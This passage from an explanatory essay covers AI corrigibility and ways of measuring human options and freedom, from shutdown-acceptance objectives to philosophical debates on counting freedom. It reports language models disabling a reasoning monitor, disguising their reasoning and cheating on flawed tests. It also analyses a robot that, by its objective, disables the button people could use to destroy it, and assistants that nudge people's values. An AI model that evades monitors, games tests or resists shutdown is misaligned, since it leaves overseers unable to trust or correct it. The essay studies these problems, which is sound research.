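3. Pay the agent that estimate as soon as it chooses the action, whether or not it refuses, and let it ignore all later rewards.
4. Add a small bonus δ (delta) for accepting updates.

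Suppose the target is worth 1 and is five steps away, or eight if the agent presses the button first. The tile sends a request half the time, γ is 0.9, and δ is 0.01.

| The agent's choice | Value under the original goal | Reward under the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight there, refuse requests | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Press the button first, refuse requests | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Press the button first, accept requests | 0.43 | 0.44 |
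| Go straight there, accept requests | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The new goal moves the behaviour the designer wants from last place to first. Hudson proves that an agent with this goal accepts updates and does as well on the original goal as before, up to the first update request. The proof assumes that the original goal assigns no value to its own survival, and that the agent's choice of goal doesn't change how the world responds to its actions. An extended version also penalises the agent for creating other agents that resist updates. It needs a list of the actions that create them, and writing that list is close to the problem Armstrong raised about defining a subagent.

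Hudson tested the method in a gridworld with two kinds of shutdown tile, only one of which was an approved channel. The agent was supposed to accept requests from the approved kind and disable the other. Agents trained with the new goal usually did so, while agents trained in four other ways almost never did. In a second gridworld, picking unripe fruit under supervision triggered an update. A large bonus for updates worked about as well there as the new goal, but agents with the bonus often passed over ripe fruit to look for supervised unripe fruit.

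A third test gave three language models programming tasks that they could pass only by exploiting flaws in the tests. A monitor read their reasoning and would shut them down if it detected a plan to cheat. When Hudson told the models that they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. When they were also instructed to pursue the transformed goal, they disabled it 1% of the time, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%. They still cheated about 92% of the time, because the transformation doesn't improve the goal. The models were only instructed to pursue the new goal, so the test doesn't show whether training would produce the same behaviour.

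Removing an agent's reasons to block correction doesn't give it a reason to keep correction possible. Hudson points out that the method doesn't discourage actions that block updates when the agent loses nothing by taking them, and that an agent may prevent its own shutdown by accident. If the storeroom's off-switch is behind the locked door, the agent loses nothing by keeping the key, so the new goal gives it no reason to hang the key up. A penalty based on whether the next supervisor can reach the switch would give it a reason.

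The method also protects whoever controls the update channel. Hudson warns that somebody could use updates to make a broadly beneficial agent serve private interests, and calls for care over who may send updates and what they may change. An operator who fears this has a low q and, by the earlier arithmetic, would rather decide now.

### Power now and power later

Heitzig and Potham protect later people by adding up power over time as well as across people. If P(xₜ) is everyone's total power at step t, the robot's long-term objective is

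L = −log₂ E[(Σₜ γᵗ · 2^(−η·P(xₜ)))^ρ]

Here γ discounts later power. A higher η (eta) makes the robot more averse to uneven power over time, and a higher ρ (rho) makes it more averse to uncertainty. The table shows how six bits score over two steps with no uncertainty, γ at 0.9, and η and ρ both at 1.

| Power now | Power next | L |
|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 3 bits | 2.07 |
| 4 bits | 2 bits | 1.80 |
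| 2 bits | 4 bits | 1.71 |
| 5 bits | 1 bit | 1.06 |

The robot prefers people's power to be spread evenly over time and, if the spread has to be uneven, prefers them to have more of it sooner. Heitzig and Potham wanted to limit how far a robot could trade later power for present power, but over longer periods the limit depends heavily on the discount factor γ. Suppose people's total power is 3 bits, and the robot can raise it to 4 bits for 30 steps, after which it would be 0 bits forever. With γ = 0.9, the robot accepts, because the early gain reduces the sum in the formula by 0.60 and the later loss adds only 0.37. With γ = 0.99, the value in their gridworld experiment, the gain reduces the sum by 1.6 and the loss adds 65, so the robot refuses.

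The formula gives overseers no special place, and being able to stop the robot adds to a person's power like any other option.

### Confirmation, pausing and destruction

Even so, Heitzig and Potham derive some behaviour that would help an overseer. In one example, a person wants the robot to do either A or B but gives the wrong answer with probability ε each time it asks. The robot can commit to acting only after it has heard the same choice k times in a row, with each answer taking one step. If an answer doesn't match, they start again. The person's capability to get what they want is

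γᵏ(1 − ε)ᵏ / [1 − γᵏ(1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ − εᵏ)]

where γ is now the person's discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and a 10% error rate, this gives:

| Answers required | Requests for confirmation | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.891 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.964 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.958 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.941 |

The robot asks for confirmation once, because the person would then have to make two mistakes in a row to cause the wrong action, and further requests would lose more through delay than they gain in accuracy. Under the formula, the robot should obey at once if the error rate is 1% and ask twice if it is 40%. At 50% it stops asking, because the answers carry no information. A robot that maximised ordinary empowerment would never ask, because that measure assumes people make no mistakes.

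The same reasoning is less reassuring when the person wants to stop the robot. In another example, a person has y bits of power while the robot is running and helping, and a lower amount, x bits, otherwise. A working pause button adds one bit, and a working destroy button adds another. If the buttons work, the person pauses the robot with probability p and destroys it with probability q at each step. The robot decides which buttons to leave working.

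Heitzig and Potham find that, for most settings, the robot leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because a pause removes its help only temporarily while destruction removes it permanently. The robot disables both buttons if it expects people to pause it very often or depend on it heavily. It leaves both working if it expects that people will almost never destroy it.

Their numerical example has y = 100 and x = 90, and the robot allows pausing if p is below about 1/11. But the calculation in their appendix raises these figures to a fixed power, while the formula for L uses them as exponents. With L itself, and with η and the inequality parameter ξ both equal to 1, the robot allows pausing if

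γp < 1/(2^(y−x) − 1)

A robot whose help is worth two bits allows pausing as long as p is below about a third, but one whose help is worth ten bits allows it only if p is below about one in a thousand. When its help is worth two bits, p = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the robot leaves the destroy button working only if q is below about one in a thousand. The general pattern still holds after the correction, but a very helpful robot is much less willing to let people pause it than the published example suggests.

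The robot thus removes the stopping options that people are most likely to use. It also relies on its own estimate of how much it helps, and a later overseer is most likely to need the destroy button when that estimate is wrong. Carey and Everitt would call such a robot disobedient. Heitzig and Potham suggest building in a small chance that the robot will break down or become corrupted and start reducing people's power. They mean this mainly to keep people from depending too much on the robot, but it should also give the robot a reason to leave the destroy button working.

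### Overseers whom the agent has influenced

Giving priority to people's later judgement assumes that the judgement will be their own. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that an AI system can do what people want while gradually narrowing what they want. They simulated a person choosing repeatedly among four options with the same long-run average reward. When only random outside influences changed how much the person valued each option, the person still chose all four about equally often over 10,000 choices.

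Then they added an assistant that recommended the option it thought the person valued most and slightly raised that value each time. Each nudge was 1/200 the size of the random influence. By the end, the person chose a single option nearly all the time. Small nudges can do this because random changes partly cancel out. After 10,000 steps, random changes of size 1 typically add up to about 100, while nudges of 0.005 in the same direction add up to 50. The person also chose the favoured option more often as its value rose, which reinforced the effect.

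When the assistant knew only the person's original values, the person's choices still narrowed, but less. The choices stayed open when there was a hard limit on how far the assistant could change a value, though Mitelut and colleagues call this result trivial because the limit rules out the problem directly. The simulations show what happens if an assistant's advice changes people's values in this way, but they don't measure whether real assistants have this effect.

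All four options stayed open, so reachability and the original form of empowerment would show no loss, but effective empowerment would fall. In the storeroom example, an agent could raise q by influencing the next supervisor until they agreed with the present operator. Waiting would then look safe to the operator, but the next supervisor would no longer provide an independent check.

Formal definitions of shutdown cover only part of this problem. Carey and Everitt note that an agent could meet all three of their conditions and still influence people's moods or preferences, as long as it also did enough good. Their example is an agent that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. Mitelut and colleagues conclude that AI systems will increasingly have to judge the long-term effects on people's agency themselves, because people often can't tell when they are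 losing control. The agent would then be making the judgement that later overseers are supposed to make.

None of these studies includes a gridworld with a later overseer as a separate party. The off-switch world that Turner and colleagues used has no supervisor who must reach the switch, and Hudson's gridworlds have update signals but no people sending them. In the Toronto experiments, those who arrive later don't correct the first agent. Experimenters could test this directly by putting the off-switch behind the storeroom's locked door and letting the agent finish a job for one supervisor. A second supervisor with different wishes would then arrive, and they could record how often that person reached the switch in time.

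## Whether options can be counted without judging which ones matter

Recording how often a supervisor reaches an off-switch is easy because whoever sets up the experiment has already decided that the switch matters. Reachability, attainable utility and empowerment are supposed to work without such decisions. A sceptic would say that whoever lists the states or goals still makes them, so no measure of options is neutral between people who care about different things. Philosophers and economists have argued for decades over the closely related question of whether anyone can measure how much freedom a person has.

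### Four cups of tea

A person who can have either tea or water has two possible outcomes, which gives them 1 bit of empowerment. If an assistant pours the tea into four identical cups, and the list of states records which cup the person takes, there are five possible outcomes. Their empowerment rises to log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits, although nobody cares which cup they drink from.

The assistant could instead have unlocked a door, letting the person go outside. Unlocking the door gives three outcomes, or log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits, which is less than pouring the tea gives, so an assistant that maximises empowerment pours the tea. If the list recorded only what the person drinks and where they are, the extra cups would add no outcomes, and the same assistant would unlock the door.

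Attainable utility has the same weakness when every state gets its own random reward. Under the k/(k + 1) rule used for the storeroom, the cups raise the person's average score from 0.67 to 0.83, while the door raises it only to 0.75.

The storeroom figures also depend on how the back room is described. They are based on four cells, but a designer could have recorded the room as a single place or divided each cell into four shelf positions. The table shows what the person loses in each case when the agent keeps the key.

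| Description of the back room | Places on the list | Fall in average reachability (γ = 1) | Fall in empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One place | 7 | 0.14 | 0.22 bits |
| Four cells | 10 | 0.40 | 0.74 bits |
| Sixteen shelf positions | 22 | 0.73 | 1.87 bits |

The person gets nothing in exchange for the back room, so any list of options that includes it will show a loss, as all three descriptions do. But the loss in bits is more than eight times as large in the last row as in the first, and its size matters when the agent weighs it against a task reward or somebody else's gain. A list that leaves out the back room shows no loss. Similarly, an agent whose list records only where people stand gives no protection to a colleague who cares about the order of the tools in a drawer.

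One reply is to count goals instead of states, as Heitzig and Potham do. A goal such as "have tea" can include all four cups. If the only goals are tea and water, the person has 1 bit of power however many cups there are. Every state must belong to at least one goal, so the designer can group states together but can't leave any out.

The designer then has to judge which goals to put on the list. Heitzig and Potham hope to derive the list from what language models have learned about people's goals in general, so that the robot needs no data about individuals. Such a list would probably suit people with common goals better than people with unusual ones. Heitzig and Potham also warn that a poor choice of goals, or of how finely to describe the world, could lead to "wishful thinking" by the system.

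Empowerment calculated from raw states has a serious problem, because an agent can raise its score by adding possible outcomes that nobody wants. A goal-based measure can avoid this, but its designer has to state which outcomes count as the same. The designer can also merge and split the measure's goals to see whether the agent's choices change.

### Three axioms and a train

In 1990, the economists Pattanaik and Xu, in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, asked how to rank sets of options by the freedom they offer. They proposed three axioms:

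- **No choice:** Any two sets with only one option each offer the same freedom.
- **More choice:** Two different options offer more freedom than either one alone.
- **Independence:** Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

They proved that a consistent ranking that satisfies all three must depend only on the number of options. Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001) explain in *Ranking Sets of Objects* why the first axiom isn't absurd. Someone who prefers tea to water can still say that having only tea and having only water offer equal freedom, if they are ranking freedom and not the quality of the drink.

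The theorem's proof also gives a reason to doubt its independence axiom. By the no-choice axiom, having only a train offers the same freedom as having only a red car. With a blue car added to both sets, independence implies that a blue car and a train offer the same freedom as a blue car and a red car. Repeated swaps of this kind make all sets of the same size rank equally. But a car and a train seem to offer more freedom than two cars of different colours, as Pattanaik and Xu noted. A blue car adds much more for someone who has only a train than for someone who already has a red car, which independence does not allow.

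Amartya Sen objected to counting options without considering what they are worth. A simple count treats a choice between three painful illnesses as offering as much freedom as a choice between three good jobs. Sen thought it "absurd to dissociate the extent of our freedom from our preferences". The opposite extreme is to rank a set by its best option alone, but by that measure a person who prefers tea to water loses nothing when water is no longer offered. Attainable utility ranks sets this way when there is only one goal.

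Ian Carter, a political philosopher who has written a book on measuring freedom, thinks that weighting options by value measures something other than freedom. In the interview *Grounding Equal Freedom* (2021), he argues that if a set of options counts for more because the things in it are valuable, we could talk about those values and drop the word "freedom". He believes that freedom is also valuable as such. If so, it must come in degrees, and its definition shouldn't depend on what any option is worth. Carter bases his own measure on the extent of physical action open to a person.

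Garnett (2016), in *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets*, compares options to apples. We can ask separately who has the most, the most varied or the best. For example, a state that allows only heterosexual marriage but offers dozens of typefaces for the licence gives couples many options but little variety.

Garnett asks how a state should rank options if it wants to stay neutral between its citizens' values. One reason for neutrality is that the state might be wrong about what is valuable. If you are sure that the blue car is best, your other options protect you in case you are wrong, and a train does this better than a red car. AI designers keep options open for a similar reason. That reason supports preserving a variety of options, but the usual formulas mostly reward having many.

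Measuring how varied options are also requires judging which differences matter. Most people think that someone who could become a poet or a baseball pitcher has more varied options than someone who could become a pitcher or a shortstop, another baseball position. Someone who sorted jobs by their first letter would instead group the poet with the pitcher. Physical measurements don't remove the need for judgement either. Drinking any of fifty different wines has much the same physical effects as drinking any of fifty merlots, but the first list is more varied.

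Garnett concludes that a neutral ranking should combine the value of particular options, their variety and their number. He includes number in case the options have been grouped wrongly, and does not settle the exact weights. He notes that people can agree about variety while disagreeing about value. Two people with opposite views on abortion can agree that contraceptives from two packets offer less variety than a contraceptive and an abortion. A designer who groups similar outcomes is therefore likely to face less disagreement than one who ranks outcomes by value.

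The economist Robert Sugden is more sceptical. He argues that any way of dividing up options relies on assumptions about what people normally want, so it is biased against people with original aims. He concludes that opportunity can't be measured. Carter replies that a definition can be free of value terms even if people have ethical reasons for choosing it, and that neutrality is a matter of degree. Garnett thinks this partly misreads Sugden, who was asking for neutrality between all possible values. But he agrees with Carter that our reasons for wanting to measure opportunity can help us choose between measures, which leaves the question of which measure is best.

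A designer can also compare sets of options without counting them. Foster's *Freedom, Opportunity & Wellbeing* covers rankings that use several preferences a person might have. One set is at least as good as another if its best option is at least as good as the other's best under every one of those preferences. Turner's non-obstruction condition has the same form, with possible goals in place of preferences. Identical cups make no difference to such a comparison, but it often gives no answer. If some preferences favour the set with the train and others favour the set with a second car, neither set ranks higher. The designer still has to choose which preferences to include.

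Sen's objection shows that the number of options somebody has doesn't measure how well off they are, so a designer who counts options has to say what the count is for. The objection doesn't show that counting is impossible.

### Ten exits through one door

A list of single options may not show that using one rules out another. A robber who says "your money or your life" leaves you free to keep either one, but not both. Carter therefore counts combinations of options that a person could use together.

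The same thing can happen between people. In an example published in 1983, the philosopher G. A. Cohen imagined ten people in a locked room with one heavy key. Anyone can use the key to leave, but the door then closes and nobody else can ever get out. Each person is free to leave only as long as the others stay, so adding up individual options gives ten exits, even though only one person can ever leave. Cohen was challenging the claim that workers under capitalism are free because any one of them could rise out of the working class.

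In *Does collective unfreedom matter?*, Schmidt (2020) compares this room with one that everybody can leave, one after another. If each person's options are to stay or to leave, and the calculation assumes that everyone else stays, each of the ten people has 1 bit in either room, so both rooms total 10 bits.

The difference appears when we count what the ten can do together. In Cohen's room, either nobody leaves or exactly one person does, so there are 11 possible outcomes, or 3.46 bits. In the open room, any combination of people can leave, so there are 1,024 outcomes, or 10 bits.

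Weighting people differently won't help, because the individual figures are the same in both rooms. Heitzig and Potham's inequality-averse total, for example, is −2.32 for both if the robot expects everybody to stay. In a footnote, Heitzig and Potham suggest that designers could also calculate a group's power from the goals its members can achieve together. But ten people form 1,023 possible groups, and Schmidt objects that there is no obvious way to decide which groups matter, since everyone also belongs to groups like "people with my surname".

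The philosopher John Gray used the example of a telephone system to argue against the view that an option counts only if everybody could use it at once. Telephone networks can't carry calls from all their subscribers at the same time, but we don't normally say that this makes the subscribers unfree.

Counting joint outcomes gives a more sensible answer than this all-or-nothing rule. Suppose ten subscribers share three outside lines. At most three of them can be on the phone at once, which allows 176 combinations, or 7.46 bits. That is less than the 10 bits they would have with a line each, but far more than the zero they would have without telephones.

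But a joint count doesn't show who is in control. If one person controlled ten separate doors remotely and could decide who left, there would still be 1,024 outcomes, or 10 bits, even if the other nine people could do nothing.

Schmidt keeps the focus on individuals. He thinks the people in Cohen's room are unfree because each one's chance to leave depends on what the others decide. This is a republican view of freedom, in which other people's unchecked power over you makes you less free even if they never use it. A friend who can visit your house doesn't have this kind of power over you, because you can refuse to open the door.

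Matthew Kramer, another philosopher, says instead that the prisoners in Cohen's room have less freedom because leaving and trapping nine people is a less valuable option than leaving without trapping anyone. Schmidt tests this with a variation in which nine of the ten prisoners are criminals who would serve only the sentences they deserve. The tenth is innocent, has to wait two hours before being allowed to leave, and would be locked up for life if anyone else left. The innocent prisoner would do nothing wrong by leaving, so Kramer's reason for valuing the option less doesn't apply. But for those two hours, the innocent prisoner's freedom depends entirely on the other nine.

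A simple way to measure this dependence is to recalculate each person's options, assuming that any one other person might act first and act against them.

| | Cohen's room | Open room | Ten subscribers, three lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of individual options, others inactive | 10 bits | 10 bits | 10 bits |
| Joint outcomes | 3.46 bits | 10 bits | 7.46 bits |
| One person's options if one other person acts against them | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |

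The last row separates Cohen's room from the telephone system because a single caller can block only one line. This agrees with Schmidt's view that other subscribers have very little power over you unless they coordinate. If three hostile callers could coordinate, the last figure would also be zero, so the designer has to decide how many people might act together against someone.

The locked room example therefore shows that any total based on individual options is wrong if it assumes everyone else's behaviour stays fixed, whatever weights the designer chooses. Changing that assumption can correct the total.

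### When one person's freedom is another's loss

In Cohen's room, people's options conflict because there is only one way out. Hillel Steiner, whose early work on measuring freedom includes *How Free* (1983), argues that people's freedoms always conflict in this way. He treats freedom to act as control over the space and objects an action requires. If one person gains control of something, somebody else can no longer control it, so the total amount of freedom in a group never changes.

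If Steiner is right, an agent cannot change the total, and the only question is how to divide it. Carter rejects the argument because he thinks the total can vary with property rules, scarcity and people's willingness to cooperate. The storeroom example supports him if we count the cells each person can reach. When only the operator can use the key, the operator can reach ten cells and a colleague six, for a total of 16. When the key is on the hook, both can reach all ten, for a total of 20. But if each cell has to be under one person's exclusive control, the total is always ten, as Steiner says.

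This disagreement also affects what a fair distribution of freedom would be. Dividing freedom equally is enough if the total is fixed. But if the total can vary, a society where everybody has equally little freedom would still satisfy equality, so Carter wants people to have equal freedom and as much of it as possible.

Options to harm or control others are a harder case. In *Libertarianism and Liberty, Part 3*, Zwolinski asks whether abolishing slavery in the United States increased the total amount of freedom. Enslaved people gained control of their own labour, and slaveholders lost the power to command it.

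A plain sum of empowerment can be the same under slavery as after abolition, which is alarming. Suppose a slaveholder decides which of two fields each of ten people will work in. There are 1,024 possible arrangements, so this power gives the slaveholder 10 bits of empowerment and the workers none. After abolition, each worker chooses a field and gains 1 bit, while the slaveholder loses 10. The sum stays the same, as it did when the storeroom's operator gained control over a colleague, but the inequality-averse total rises.

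Carter objects that if rights determine what counts as freedom, freedom can't be a reason for having those rights. This objection applies to the possible reply that slaveholders lost no freedom that should count because they never had a right to command anyone. A designer could still exclude harmful options from the count, but would first need a list of harms, and that list would determine much of the result.

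Heitzig and Potham don't exclude options to harm others. They expect their robot to be reluctant to give people these options because its objective penalizes inequality. How reluctant it is depends on whether it expects people to use them.

Suppose Ann and Ben each have four goals they are sure to attain, which gives each of them 2 bits of power. The robot can give Ann a lock that would confine Ben to where he already is. Ann could then combine each of her goals with having Ben locked in or not, which gives her eight goals and 3 bits. If the robot is certain that she won't use the lock, Ben still has 2 bits, and the total rises from 1 to 1.42.

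If Ann uses the lock with probability p, Ben can be sure of only one goal, and his chance of attaining each of the others is 1 − p. With the suggested ζ of 2 and an inequality aversion of ξ = 1, the total still rises if p is below about 25%. A robot that also counted people's later power would be stricter, since Ben would have no choice left once Ann had used the lock. Heitzig and Potham say they have not yet studied people's ability to affect each other's power, and that others should do so.

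Another reply is to protect some options absolutely and use the measure only for the rest. The robot could refuse to hand over the lock, regardless of the total, because Ben has a right to leave the room. Heitzig and Potham appeal to a similar idea, minimal individual rights, to justify protecting a person's last bit of choice so strongly.

But bits measure only how many options someone has. Someone confined to a cell with four identical cups of tea has 2 bits of empowerment if the list of options records each cup separately, so a rule that protected only a person's last bit wouldn't help them. A right to leave the cell would help, but somebody has to decide that leaving matters more than choosing a cup.
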